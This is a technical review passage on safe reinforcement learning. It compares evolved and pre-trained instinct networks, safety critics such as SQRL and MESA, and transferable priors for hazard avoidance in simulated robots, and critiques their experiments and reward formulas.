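The policy also gets only one update per goal, so evolution has to prepare most of its behaviour in advance. Fernando and colleagues recount an older experiment by Keesing and Stork, who evolved the starting weights of a network for recognising digits. When the networks learned too much in each lifetime, evolution slowed down, because they could learn to do well from any starting weights. An MLIN policy, by contrast, needs starting weights from which one update is enough.

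### What the instinct added

Grbic and Risi compared the evolved agent with four others. One had evolved in the same way but without an instinct network. Another, "pure RL", started from random weights with $\sigma = 0.05$. The last two were versions of the MLIN agent itself, one with its instinct switched off and one with its policy replaced by a random one. Each agent explored for 4,000 steps and then received one PPO update. (The researchers equate the 4,000 steps with about 40 trajectories, which fits the 100-step episodes in the navigation task of Finn and colleagues better than their own 20-step episodes.)

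| Agent | Policy at the start | Instinct | Distance score | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLIN | evolved with the instinct | evolved | −3.9 ± 1.5 | 0.05 ± 0.2 |
| Meta-learning without instinct | evolved alone | none | −11.3 ± 10.4 | 0.03 ± 0.16 |
| MLIN, instinct removed | evolved with the instinct | none | −8.2 ± 0.37 | 8.6 ± 2.0 |
| MLIN, random policy | random | evolved | −13.7 ± 2.2 | 33.4 ± 6.6 |
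| Pure RL | random | none | −13.3 ± 2.4 | 75.9 ± 48.3 |

The figures are averages over 20 repetitions, and a distance score closer to zero is better. Grbic and Risi conclude that only MLIN both avoids the zones and gets close to the goals, and the table supports that conclusion.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that the instinct made the agent safe, because the agent that evolved without an instinct had just as few violations. If each repetition covered all four goals, the averages and spreads fit four violations in 80 runs for MLIN and two in 80 for the other agent. The instinct improved the distance score from $-11.3$ to $-3.9$, at about the same level of safety during exploration. The safety came from evolving agents under a heavy penalty for violations, which both methods did.

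The difference is likely because a policy without an instinct has few ways to explore safely. It can reduce its noise or stay near the centre, but either makes it harder to learn where the goal is. An instinct can restrain the agent near the zones and leave it free to explore elsewhere. This is a guess, since the researchers do not report how much noise the evolved policies used.

The spread of 10.4 for the agent without an instinct also needs explaining. No agent can score much above $-1$, so an average of $-11.3$ with that spread means some runs scored far below $-12.7$, the score for standing still. If the score measures only distance, the agent must have moved away from its goal in those runs. Grbic and Risi write that this agent cannot consistently reach the goals without colliding with the hazard zones, which is odd given that it has only 0.03 violations. Both could be true if the collisions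 happened in the final episode and the violation count covers only exploration. Penalties from the final episode might then also have entered the distance score, despite its name, and widened the spread. In that case the agent would be less safe than we would infer from its violation count. The paper gives no separate count for the final episode.

The gap in distance scores is probably not due to chance, since it is about three times its standard error if the 20 repetitions are independent. It is unclear from the paper whether the repetitions used one evolved agent or several, but MLIN also had higher average fitness across five evolutionary runs in the plane with hazards.

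Two features of the comparison could have favoured MLIN. Grbic and Risi halved the output of the policy that evolved alone, because this improved its performance and roughly matched the average modulation signal at the start of MLIN's evolution. Halving also limits the agent's speed, but at half speed it could still have scored about $-3$ in an empty plane, so the limit explains little of the gap. MLIN also has a second network, so it has more weights to evolve. The extra weights did not help in a plane without hazards, where the agent without an instinct learned the task quickly and MLIN took longer to evolve. They attribute the delay to the difficulty of optimising two networks at once.

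Pure RL is a weak baseline for speed of learning. It starts from random weights and can't be expected to learn to navigate in one update, and its score of $-13.3$ is slightly worse than standing still. A more informative comparison would train pure RL until it reached the goals and count the violations along the way. The experiments also include no shield, safety critic or safety layer, so they don't show whether an evolved instinct protects better than those components.

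### How much it protects by itself

The run with the random policy tests whether the instinct also protects a policy it has never been paired with. The policy had the same kind of random weights and the same noise as in pure RL, and adding the evolved instinct reduced violations by 56 percent, from 75.9 to 33.4. Grbic and Risi take this to mean that the instinct alone can steer a random policy away from hazards. That interpretation is generous, because the agent still violated the constraint about 33 times in 4,000 steps.

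The evolved policy alone reduced violations more than the evolved instinct alone. With the instinct removed, the policy committed 8.6 violations, 89 percent fewer than pure RL. If the two reductions were independent, the complete agent would have had about 3.8 violations, but it had 0.05. Much of MLIN's safety must therefore come from co-adaptation, meaning that each network evolved to fit the other's behavior.

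Some of this may be an artefact of how the researchers tested the agent's parts separately. The random policy used a noise level of 0.05, while the evolved policy used a level set by evolution, and a lower level would reduce violations without any co-adaptation. Removing the instinct also sends the policy's actions to the environment at full strength, although the policy evolved with an instinct that scaled them down, so the figure of 8.6 may overstate how dangerous the policy is. Running the random policy at the evolved noise level would have resolved the doubt about noise.

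Still, the blending rule makes co-adaptation likely. Suppose a hazard zone lies to the agent's right. The instinct sets $m = 0.5$ and adds a push of $-0.03$, that is, to the left. The evolved policy has a habit of proposing only a small move of 0.04 to the right at this spot. The executed move is

$$0.5 \times 0.04 - 0.03 = -0.01,$$

and the agent backs away. A random policy might propose 0.1 at the same spot. The executed move is then 0.02, and the agent continues towards the zone.

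Fitness depends only on the executed move. During evolution, the instinct works only with the policy from the same individual, or with descendants of that pair, so once the two are safe together, selection does not favour a stronger push from the instinct. Evolution could have produced an instinct that works with any policy, but the fitness function does not favour one. Scoring each instinct with several different policies would have created selection pressure for such an instinct.

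The evolved instinct seems to rely on moderate pushes. Grbic and Risi mapped its average contribution to the executed action across the plane and found that this contribution had grown over the generations and pointed in a different direction near the hazard zones than in the surrounding area. The instinct redirected the policy's actions without blocking them completely. A year later, Grbic and Risi acknowledged that it had evolved to depend on the policy's expected behavior around hazards, so it did not need the proposed action as an input.

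The distance scores show that the instinct also helped with the task, since switching it off worsened the agent's score from $-3.9$ to $-8.2$. If the instinct had only held the agent back near hazards, removing it should have made the goals easier to reach. The instinct has no information about which of the four goals is active, so it cannot direct the agent to the right one, but it can guide the agent along routes that avoid the zones. The evolved policy apparently depended on that guidance, even though the design separates safety from the task.

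*EVO-RL* (2020), published the same summer, describes a related design in which an agent is born with an instinctive behaviour that learning cannot alter, but has no learned behaviour until it trains in its environment. Its instinct therefore cannot rely on an inherited task policy, whereas an MLIN agent inherits both networks already fitted to each other.

Some other designs, unlike MLIN's instinct, maintain safety even when the policy acts at random. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), a learned policy flies a quadcopter by switching between controller settings, and it may choose only from a set constructed to keep the flight safe. The experiments compare the trained policy with policies that choose at random 10, 30 or 100 percent of the time. The fully random policy earned less reward than the trained one ($-2{,}353$ against $-1{,}873$) and switched settings far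 more often (987 times on average against 27). But the quadcopter stayed safe under all four policies, and its largest tilt was similar. In MLIN, by contrast, a random policy raised the violations from 0.05 to 33.4. The drawback is that constructing the safe set takes knowledge of the aircraft's dynamics, while MLIN needs only a penalty and a simulator.

### How new the new goals were

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, MLIN agents learn to navigate to new targets. However, the four test goals were the same four that evolution had used to score every individual. They were new to the policy only in that each lifetime began with no memory of them. With so few goals, evolution can build a route to each one into the starting weights. The agent would still have to learn from reward which route is right, but it would only be choosing among four known options.

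The original version of the navigation task was more demanding in this respect because Finn and colleagues drew each goal at random from a unit square. *Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination* (2025) uses the same task and evaluates its agents on 20 goals that they did not encounter in training.

The choice of training goals can strongly affect test scores. *Robust Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-Based Task Sampling* (2022) trained agents with MAML on goals up to 0.5, 1 or 2 units from the centre along each axis and tested them on goals up to 3 units away. The average score was $-204$ after training on the narrowest range and $-150$ after training on the widest. The paper's own training method scored only 4 to 8 points higher than MAML at each range. These tests on unseen goals suggest that MLIN's distance score would be worse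 for goals far from the four it evolved with. None of them included hazards, so they don't indicate what would happen to its violations.

The hazard zones never moved either, and the instinct received the agent's coordinates. It could therefore have memorized where the zones were, for example by learning to push left whenever the horizontal coordinate is near 0.2, without using the range-finders. Such an instinct would protect the agent in this plane but fail if a zone moved, whereas one that relied on the range-finders might still work. Moving the zones after evolution, or withholding the coordinates, would have distinguished the two, but the published experiments do neither.

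The algorithm resets the policy to its inherited weights before every goal and updates it once, so the instinct only protects a policy that is one update away from the weights it evolved with. PPO also limits the size of that update. After hundreds of updates, or after several goals in a row without a reset, the policy might behave near hazards in ways that did not occur while the instinct was evolving. The violation count could then rise from 0.05 towards the random policy's 33.4. The 2019 walker, which kept learning as its legs grew, would have been a harder test of an instinct than the task for which MLIN evolved.

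### The cost of evolving it, and later work

Evolving the instinct takes a lot of experience. With 480 individuals, four goals and 2,000 exploratory steps per goal, each generation takes 3.8 million steps. Grbic and Risi show the instinct at generations 1, 100 and 250, and reaching the last of these takes about 960 million steps. The resulting agent then learns from 4,000 steps. Many of the early steps in evolution are also unsafe. At the violation rate of pure RL, the first generation alone would spend about 70,000 steps in hazard zones. This is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable for a physical robot, so the instinct has to evolve in simulation and then work in the real world. The 2020 experiments did not attempt that transfer.

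*Safer reinforcement learning through evolved instincts* (2020), a two-page version of the work, makes a slightly weaker claim than the longer paper. Its abstract describes agents as "minimizing collisions", while the longer paper's abstract describes them as not colliding with any of the zones. The weaker wording better fits the average of 0.05 violations. The two-page version also describes the standard meta-trained network as performing poorly, which is true of that network's distance score but not of its violation count.

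MLIN appears to have no published independent replication. The project page for *Safety and Life-long Reinforcement Learning* at the IT University of Copenhagen, the researchers' own university, lists only the 2020 paper and its 2021 successor as related research. The research laboratory HRL includes instincts and reflexes among the mechanisms of its lifelong-learning system STELLAR, but this does not replicate the 2020 results.

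Grbic and Risi named harder environments as the next step, in particular Safety Gym, where agents push objects and avoid moving dangers. When they took that step in 2021, they dropped the evolutionary outer loop, which they now considered computationally demanding and unnecessary for safe learning. They trained the new instinct network on a single task while the policy stayed fixed.

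## Training the protective component on one task and reusing it

Grbic and Risi's 2021 method, instinct-regulated reinforcement learning (IR²L), trains an instinct network on a single task where mistakes do no harm, then freezes it and pairs it with an untrained policy on each new task.

The instinct trains for 300 rounds of 215 episodes, each 1,000 steps long, for a total of 64.5 million steps. That is far fewer than MLIN's evolution took in a simpler environment, although the policy the instinct trains against requires some additional steps.

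### Two phases of pre-training

The experiments use a modified version of Safety Gym. The agent is a point that drives forwards or backwards and turns. Hazards are circles on the floor that the agent can cross, and every step inside one counts as a collision. The agent has a separate ring of 16 simulated range sensors for each type of object, so a hazard produces the same kind of reading in every task.

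Pre-training uses a task called Goal, in which the agent must reach a green cylinder that moves to a random place each time the agent reaches it. In the first phase, a policy learns this task without hazards. In the second, the researchers freeze the policy and add 24 hazards in a grid. The instinct starts with random weights and learns by PPO to change the policy's actions. Because the policy never learned to avoid hazards, it drives straight through them, which gives the instinct many collisions to learn from.

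Only the network that is learning adds exploration noise to its outputs. That network is the instinct in the second phase and the policy on a new task.

IR²L blends the two actions by the same rule as MLIN, but it uses a single modulation signal $m$ for the whole action, whereas MLIN uses one for each direction of movement. The instinct therefore cannot stop the agent from driving forwards without also taking over its steering.

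Unlike MLIN's instinct, the IR²L instinct also receives the policy's proposed action, because it can't rely on an untrained policy to behave consistently near hazards. Given the same sensor readings, the policy may propose turning away from a hazard, which the instinct should allow, or driving into it, which the instinct should prevent.

Pre-training gives the instinct limited practice at telling the policy's proposals apart. The frozen policy acts without noise, so it always makes the same proposal in a given state. An instinct could learn to predict that proposal from the goal's position and ignore the extra input, but this would fail with a random policy. Moving the goal helps because the same arrangement of hazards then occurs with different proposals. Grbic and Risi report no results without the extra input, so it is unclear how much it contributes.

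### The instinct's reward

At each step, the instinct receives the reward

$$r^{I} = (1 - hH)\; m\, r\, D ,$$

where $h$ is 1 if the agent is in a hazard and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is the distance by which the agent has just come closer to the goal. The constant $H$ sets the penalty for a collision, and $D$ scales the whole reward. After a search, Grbic and Risi chose $H = 100$ and $D = 15$.

Suppose the agent comes 0.02 units closer to the goal and the instinct leaves the policy's action alone, so $m = 1$. The reward for a safe step and for a collision is then

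$$(1-0)\times 1 \times 0.02 \times 15 = 0.3, \qquad (1-100)\times 1 \times 0.02 \times 15 = -29.7 .$$

At this speed, ten steps in hazards cancel the reward from the other 990 steps of an episode. With $H = 2$, a step in a hazard would cancel the reward from only one safe step, so driving straight through would often increase the total reward.

The factor $m$ discourages needless intervention. With $m = 0.5$, the safe step earns 0.15, and an instinct that always takes full control earns nothing. Because the reward also depends on progress towards the goal, training favours steering around a hazard over stopping in front of it. But the protective component then learns partly from the reward of the pre-training task, so its training doesn't fully separate safety from the task.

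The formula as printed is flawed because it rewards the instinct for collisions that happen while the agent is moving away from the goal. In that case $r$ is negative, and multiplying it by the other negative factor gives a positive reward. A collision with $r = -0.02$ and $m = 1$ earns the instinct $+29.7$. An agent that drives 0.1 units into a hazard towards the goal and then backs out the same way collects $-148.5$ and then $+148.5$, so it receives no net penalty before discounting. The paper mentions clipping $m$ but not $r$.

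The penalty also disappears when $m = 0$, so an instinct that takes full control inside a hazard neither loses nor earns reward by staying there. A fixed penalty for each step in a hazard would solve both problems.

The flaw may have mattered little in practice. The frozen policy moves the agent toward the goal, so $r$ is usually positive when the agent enters a hazard, and the trained instinct did learn to avoid hazards. The flaw could matter more in a task where the agent often has to move away from its goal.

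### Transfer to two new tasks

Grbic and Risi then combined the frozen instinct with randomly initialised policies on two other tasks. In Buttons, the agent has to press the correct one of four buttons, and a new button becomes correct after each press. Eight hazards lie at random positions. In Push, the agent has to cross a grid of 20 hazards and then push a box to the green cylinder on the other side.

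The researchers compared IR²L with two agents that had no instinct. One started from random weights. The other first learned Goal with hazards present and then retrained on the new task. They subtracted a penalty from every policy's reward for each step in a hazard. They chose the penalty's size to suit the agents without an instinct, so this choice did not favour IR²L.

On Buttons, the median IR²L run had 608 collisions in 64.5 million training steps, or about one per 100,000 steps (one per hundred episodes). The paper reports no medians for the other two agents, only that they collided far more. *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022) reprints the plots, whose axes reach 60,000 collisions on Buttons and 300,000 on Push. A run with 60,000 collisions would average about one per 1,000 steps.

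Over such a long run, the policy itself can learn to avoid hazards, because it also receives the penalty. The researchers had removed the instinct after training in 2020, but they did not do so here, so we can't tell how much of the later safety came from the policy. The early safety must have come largely from the instinct, because IR²L avoided hazards consistently from the start, when the policy was still random. Both agents without an instinct had large spikes in collisions at the start of training on Push.

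MLIN's instinct could have memorised where the hazards were. The result on Buttons means that IR²L's instinct must have learned to respond to its sensors rather than memorised hazard positions, because knowing the grid from Goal would be of little use among randomly placed hazards. Push is a weaker test because its hazards form a similar grid.

IR²L's reward was close to that of the other agents, but the training curves include collision penalties, which lower the scores of agents that collide more. Grbic and Risi therefore also ran 50 test episodes and counted only the task reward. In these episodes, IR²L scored slightly lower on Buttons because its agent moved more slowly. During training, hazards sometimes blocked the way to the correct button and the agent could not move at all.

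On Push, the median reward was similar for all three agents, although the pre-trained agent did better in some episodes. But this task is a weak test of how much an instinct hinders the agent. The researchers kept the hazards away from the box and the cylinder because pushing a box around scattered hazards was too difficult, so there is little reason for the instinct to interfere once the agent has crossed the grid.

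None of the agents they trained used a constrained algorithm, but they quote published results for the original Buttons task. In those results, constrained methods averaged 25 collisions per episode and a reward of at most 5, while unconstrained methods averaged 200 collisions and a reward of 25. IR²L's rate of one collision per hundred episodes looks far better, but the tasks differ, and constrained methods aim to keep collisions within a budget rather than eliminate them.

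IR²L also omits the evolved starting weights that let MLIN's policy learn from a single update. Its policy starts from random weights and trains for 64.5 million steps on the new task.

### A critic that masks risky actions

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) had already trained a protective component on one task and reused it on another. Their method, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), pre-trains a safety critic together with a policy on an easier task where failure is acceptable. The policy then continues to learn on a harder task while the critic screens its actions. The critic needs only a signal that a failure, such as a fall, has happened, not a written safety rule.

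Like the critic in Recovery RL, it estimates the discounted probability of failure after an action. If the estimate exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, SQRL gives the action a probability of zero:

$$\bar\pi(a|s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a|s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \varepsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When actions are continuous, a program can't check every one, so SQRL samples several from the policy, discards the risky ones and picks among the rest, favoring those more probable under the policy. If none passes, it executes the one with the lowest estimated risk. SQRL therefore needs no separate recovery policy, but it can only be as safe as the safest action in the sample. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much more reward in that episode.

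A poor early policy can make the critic too pessimistic, so the researchers train the critic on recent episodes in which it was already masking the policy's actions. During these episodes they prefer actions just below the threshold, because those give the most information about where the boundary lies.

The implementation departs from this idea only in computing the critic's training targets, where the researchers sample the next action from the unmasked policy. Early in training, the critic had predicted that most actions would fail and had rejected many safe ones.

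The default settings also limit how far ahead the critic can warn of a failure. With a discount factor of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, a failure that is certain to happen in seven steps has a value of $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$, so the critic allows the action that leads to it. At six steps the value is 0.12, and the critic blocks the action. This is too late if a robot needs more than six steps to recover its balance.

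The policy starts the new task with its pre-trained weights. Its objective includes a penalty for proposing actions above the threshold, with a multiplier that adjusts during training, so the policy gradually needs less masking. The published algorithm doesn't update the critic in this phase. In an appendix experiment on a four-legged robot, however, training the critic online led to a much higher reward on the new task because it made the critic less pessimistic. Freezing the critic may therefore reduce reward.

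Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated environments:

- In a navigation task with noisy movement, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long way round. It fell in about 1 percent of the time while learning.
- The four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5 percent of the time while learning the faster gait. With soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without a safety critic, it fell about three times as often.
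- A five-fingered robot hand learned to rotate a cube by a quarter turn and then had to rotate it half as far again. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but SAC earned more reward.

SAC and the other safety methods had the same pre-training and fine-tuning as SQRL, so pre-training alone doesn't explain the difference in failures. On the walking robot, SQRL also learned faster than SAC, whose performance dropped sharply whenever it tried unsafe behaviour and the episode ended early. On the cube task, the critic was sometimes too cautious. SQRL's effect on reward therefore depended on the task.

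The threshold lets a designer choose how much risk to accept. In the lava task, an agent with a threshold of 0.05 walked around the pits, while one with a threshold of 0.2 went straight between them. But the designer has to set the threshold during pre-training, since trying out values on the new task would be unsafe.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy SQRL produces on the new task keeps its discounted probability of failure below $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that a safe action always exists, and that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent will meet later. The last assumption is doubtful when the new task is harder, because a robot walking at 0.4 metres per second enters states it may never have reached at 0.3.

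The researchers also assume that the probability of an action leading into a failure is either zero or above $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, many risks that are each too small to exceed the threshold could add up. A robot with a slight chance of slipping at every step would violate this assumption. The researchers do not claim that this or any of their other assumptions holds in their experiments.

Grbic and Risi mistakenly describe SQRL as suitable for discrete actions and present continuous actions as an advantage of their own method. All three SQRL environments have continuous actions. SQRL could have been a baseline for IR²L, and a stronger one than an agent without any protection.

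### Learning from several tasks without a safety signal

IR²L and SQRL both need a signal that marks unsafe states. Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) avoid this need in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* by looking for actions that were bad in every earlier task. For example, bumping into a wall is bad wherever the goal is, while moving left is bad only if the goal is on the right. The method therefore needs several solved tasks, but not the nested loops of meta-learning.

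For each earlier task $i$, an ordinary agent has learned the values $Q_i^*(s,a)$. The method measures how much worse an action is than the best one available:

$$w_i(s,a) = \left|\frac{Q_i^*(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q_i^*(s,a')}{\max_{a'} Q_i^*(s,a')}\right| .$$

It then multiplies the average of these numbers by a measure of how evenly they are spread over the tasks, which is 1 if they are all equal. If the product exceeds a threshold, the action counts as consistently undesirable.

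Suppose there are four earlier tasks. An action with $w = 0.5$ in each task has an average of 0.5 and an evenness of 1, so the product of the two is 0.5. Another action has $w = 2$ in one task and 0 in the other three. Its average is also 0.5, but its evenness is only 0.66, so its product is 0.33. With the threshold of 0.35 that the researchers used in their first experiment, the method selects only the first action.

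For the selected actions, the method reconstructs the rewards the agent must have received in the earlier tasks. It uses these rewards to train a separate value function $Q_P$, the prior, which can learn from whatever the agent is doing, without extra interaction.

On a new task, the prior affects only random exploratory actions. If such an action has a below-average value under $Q_P$, then with probability $\rho = 0.95$ the agent redraws until it finds one whose value is at least average. Unlike an instinct network, the prior therefore offers no protection if the policy itself has learned to choose a dangerous action.

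Karimpanal and colleagues derive how much the prior reduces unsafe exploration. Let $|A|$ be the number of actions, $U$ the number that are unsafe, and $C$ the prior's correctness, which is 1 if it never passes an unsafe action as safe. The probability of an unsafe exploratory action is multiplied by

$$1 - \rho\,\frac{|A|\,C - U}{|A| - U} .$$

With four actions, one of them unsafe, a perfect prior reduces the probability of choosing the unsafe action to 5 percent of its original value. With $C = 0.9$, it falls only to about 18 percent. The researchers deliberately leave the 5 percent by keeping $\rho$ below 1 so that the agent can still try every action.

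The tests covered three environments. In ten trials in a grid world of 21 by 24 cells, an agent with a prior from four earlier goals hit fewer obstacles on the way to a fifth goal and earned more reward from the start. In 15 trials in a second grid world, an agent with a prior from four earlier tasks stepped into water less often. The third environment was a Safety Gym task with 12 hazards, where the prior came from three earlier tasks and there were only three trials. The prior again reduced collisions and improved learning. PPO with an adaptive multiplier, which had access to the constraint signal that the prior lacked, was much safer but earned little reward.

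In Safety Gym, the prior's influence also faded quickly. It shrank by 5 percent after every episode and was at about 8 percent of its initial strength after 50 of the 1,000 episodes, so the agent had almost no protection from the prior for most of its training.

The researchers also changed the first grid world to test whether the old prior was a useful starting point for learning a new one. The old prior helped in three variants where they had added or removed obstacles. In the fourth, they moved most obstacles two cells up and to the right, and the old prior was slightly worse than no prior. We would expect this from a component that receives the agent's coordinates but doesn't detect obstacles. They measured the prior's initial prediction error, not collisions, so the experiment doesn't show how dangerous the outdated prior would have been.

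### Whether one task is enough

What a component has to learn from earlier tasks seems to depend on the signal it receives. Without a safety signal, a single task isn't enough to distinguish danger from a mere detour, so Karimpanal and colleagues need several. A collision signal identifies danger directly, and with it one task was enough for IR²L to protect untrained policies on two others and for SQRL to reduce failures on harder versions of the same task.

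Pre-training on one task can leave gaps, because the component learns only about the states that occur in that task. In IR²L's pre-training task, hazards were dense and the policy often ran into them, so the instinct got good coverage of the situations a point robot encounters while driving around. The agent never had to push a box past a hazard, before or after the transfer. Several pre-training tasks might have covered more situations like that, and several policies might have exposed the instinct to a wider range of proposed actions.

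Grbic and Risi base their statement that the meta-learning loop is unnecessary only on the success of IR²L; their 2021 experiments do not include MLIN. IR²L's instinct appears to protect a random policy much better than MLIN's evolved instinct did, but the two differ in environment, inputs and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of training tasks.

A fair test would train two instincts with the same inputs and for the same number of steps, one on a single task and the other in an outer loop over many tasks. Each instinct would then protect the same untrained policies on tasks that neither instinct was trained on. Grbic and Risi did not run this test. Luo and colleagues later made a related comparison for safety critics in their work on MESA, where the robot's dynamics also change.

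## Safety critics meta-learned to adjust to new dynamics

IR²L and SQRL moved a protective component to a new task but kept the same robot. Real robots change as batteries lose voltage, actuators wear out and joints fail. The forbidden states stay the same, but different actions lead to them. For example, a half-cheetah whose hind joint has lost power must still keep its head off the ground, but a kick that used to move it forwards may now pitch it onto its head.

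A frozen critic has trouble with damage to the robot because the damage often doesn't show in the critic's inputs. Suppose a certain kick never causes a fall when a joint works but causes one 60 percent of the time when the joint is damaged. A critic that receives only the state and the action must give the same estimate for both robots. If it trains on equal amounts of data from each, it settles at 0.3, which is wrong for both. A threshold of 0.1 would then block the harmless kick on the healthy robot, while a threshold of 0.4 would allow the dangerous one on the damaged robot. More data of the same kind would not help, because the inputs don't show which robot is acting.

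In MESA, Luo and colleagues instead meta-learn a safety critic whose weights can adjust to a new robot from a small amount of data. They contrast it with the 2020 instinct network, a single filter meant to keep the policies for all tasks safe.

### The three phases of MESA

MESA starts with data recorded in training environments that share the same states, actions and constraint but have different dynamics. Each environment has a dataset of transitions $(s_t, a_t, c_t, s_{t+1})$, where $c_t$ marks a violation. The critic needs no rewards, so it could use accident logs from earlier deployments, regardless of what task the robots were doing.

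The critic, with weights $\psi$, learns by reducing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}(\psi) = \Big(Q_\psi(s_t,a_t) - \big[c_t + \gamma_{\text{risk}}(1-c_t)\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{t+1}\sim\pi}\,Q_{\bar\psi}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]\Big)^2 .$$

The target, in square brackets, is the right-hand side of Recovery RL's risk formula. A separate target network, with weights $\bar\psi$, supplies the estimate for the next step.

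In the first phase, MAML searches for good starting weights. At each iteration the algorithm draws five datasets $D_j$, takes one trial step on each, and then adjusts the starting weights according to the loss after those steps:

$$\psi'_j = \psi - \alpha_1 \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}(\psi; D_j), \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \alpha_2 \sum_j \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}(\psi'_j; D_j).$$

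The resulting critic need not be accurate for any of the training robots. It only has to become accurate quickly.

The second phase uses a dataset from the new environment that is 10 to 100 times smaller than a training dataset. The critic takes 500 gradient steps on this dataset (100 in the navigation tasks), although the first phase prepared it for only one. Luo and colleagues train the recovery policy on the same data, without MAML.

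In the third phase, the agent learns its task under Recovery RL's switching rule. The critic and the recovery policy keep learning alongside the task policy. For the half-cheetah, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.1, so the recovery policy takes over when a fall is certain to happen within ten steps. For the ant, a four-legged robot, the threshold is 0.3, which shortens the warning to five steps.

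Luo and colleagues deliberately start this phase with a critic that overestimates the risk. They attribute the overestimate to datasets that consist largely of violations, but by their own counts, violations make up about 3.5 percent of the training transitions for the half-cheetah and 28 percent for the ant. A likelier cause is that random or partly trained policies collected the data. The critic also isn't guaranteed to be cautious, because one trained on sturdy robots could underestimate the risk for a fragile one.

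### Results on five simulated systems

The experiments cover five systems, with five runs per method. In each, the agent's observations don't directly reveal the change in dynamics.

| System | What differs between environments | Violation | MESA compared with multi-task training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 and 2 | how a point responds to its actions | hitting an obstacle | slightly fewer violations |
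| Cartpole | length of the pole | pole falls below the rail or leaves it | similar |
| HalfCheetah | which joint has no power | head touches the ground | clearly fewer violations |
| Ant | which joint has no power | torso touches the ground | clearly fewer violations |

According to Luo and colleagues, MESA reduced violations by up to half while maintaining task performance. They compared it with SAC without protection, with Recovery RL trained only on the small dataset, and with CARL, an earlier method that learns a model of the dynamics and plans cautiously where the model is uncertain. CARL did best in the first navigation task. On the two damaged robots, CARL mostly satisfied the constraint, but only because it made little progress.

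The most informative comparison is with the multi-task method, which trains one critic on the pooled data from all environments, adapts it to the same small dataset, and uses the same switching rule. It therefore differs from MESA mainly in lacking the nested loops. The loops added little in the navigation tasks, where Luo and colleagues suspect that safe behaviour is much the same whatever the dynamics. The gap between the two methods was largest for the robots with disabled joints, where each form of damage requires different movements.

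Coursey and colleagues noticed something similar in 2025 while designing tests for policies that keep learning. A single policy could handle every version of the robot after milder changes, such as a different mass or friction, so they removed whole legs to make the problem hard enough. Together, these observations suggest that a fixed component may be adequate for modest wear, and that adaptation becomes worthwhile when the body changes a lot.

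A difference in learning rates weakens the comparison between MESA and multi-task training. In the second and third phases, MESA used a rate of 0.001 and the multi-task critic used 0.0003. Some of MESA's faster adjustment may come from larger steps, and the researchers did not test the two methods at the same rate.

Luo and colleagues did test a kind of damage missing from the half-cheetah's training data. In training, a joint had failed completely, whereas in the test certain joints kept 50 to 95 percent of their power. MESA again had fewer violations than multi-task training and performed the task better. They describe these dynamics as more different from the training data than those in the main experiment, which is debatable, because a weak joint lies between a healthy one and a dead one. The cartpole test was a clearer case of extrapolation, with training poles 0.4 to 0.8 units long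 and a test pole 1 unit long. MESA only matched the other methods there.

### The violations needed to adapt

The small dataset in the second phase has to come from the new robot and include failures. Luo and colleagues collected it by letting a random policy control the damaged robot. For the half-cheetah, the 40,000 transitions contain about 2,400 violations, and for the ant about 11,200. The published violation counts start in the third phase, so the claim that MESA cuts violations by up to half excludes these.

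The two violation counts are not directly comparable. A violation ends the episode in the third phase, but during data collection the episode continued, so a half-cheetah lying on its head could add a violation at every step. The 40,000 transitions amount to 40 episodes, which could contribute at most 40 violations if counted as in the third phase. That smaller number may be fairer for a simulated robot, but a real robot that thrashes on its head for hundreds of steps could damage itself more than it would in a single fall.

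Recovery RL and multi-task training use the same small dataset, so leaving its violations out of the count does not change the order of the three methods, but it does exaggerate the relative improvement. Suppose MESA had 50 violations in the third phase and multi-task training had 100. Adding 40 to each would bring the totals to 90 and 140, a reduction of 36 percent instead of 50. The omission skews the comparison with unprotected SAC more, because SAC needs no such dataset.

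Luo and colleagues also tested smaller datasets for the half-cheetah. Performance barely dropped with a quarter of the data, or ten episodes. It got worse with an eighth and worse again with a sixteenth, because the critic had too little data to learn the constraint in the new environment. If violations were spread evenly, a quarter of the data would include about 600 violating steps. The two navigation tasks needed much less data, about 100 transitions with 15 violations in one and 200 with 36 in the other.

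A designer can limit the harm done while gathering such data. *Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) has the agent try behaviour suited to each of its training tasks and stop a trial once its total cost exceeds a limit. The agent then infers the new task from the best of the recorded trials. The limit suits costs that build up gradually, such as time spent above a speed limit. It would help MESA less, because by the time a fall registers as a cost, the robot has already fallen. The limit also applies to each trial separately, so the total cost of several trials can be several times the limit. The paper's tasks differ in their cost functions but share the same dynamics, so its experiments don't show whether the approach works on a damaged robot.

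### What a critic loses when it keeps learning

MESA gives up a frozen component's protection against forgetting, since every batch of experience can change both the critic and the recovery policy.

Examples of danger may become rare in the critic's training data, because MESA adds new transitions to the same store that holds the adaptation data. After 400 further episodes of 1,000 steps, the half-cheetah's original 40,000 transitions would make up only 9 percent of the store. If the agent has become safe by then, most of the newer transitions contain no violations, so the critic trains on violations less and less often. MESA has no separate store of dangerous states like the one Lipton and colleagues gave their fear model.

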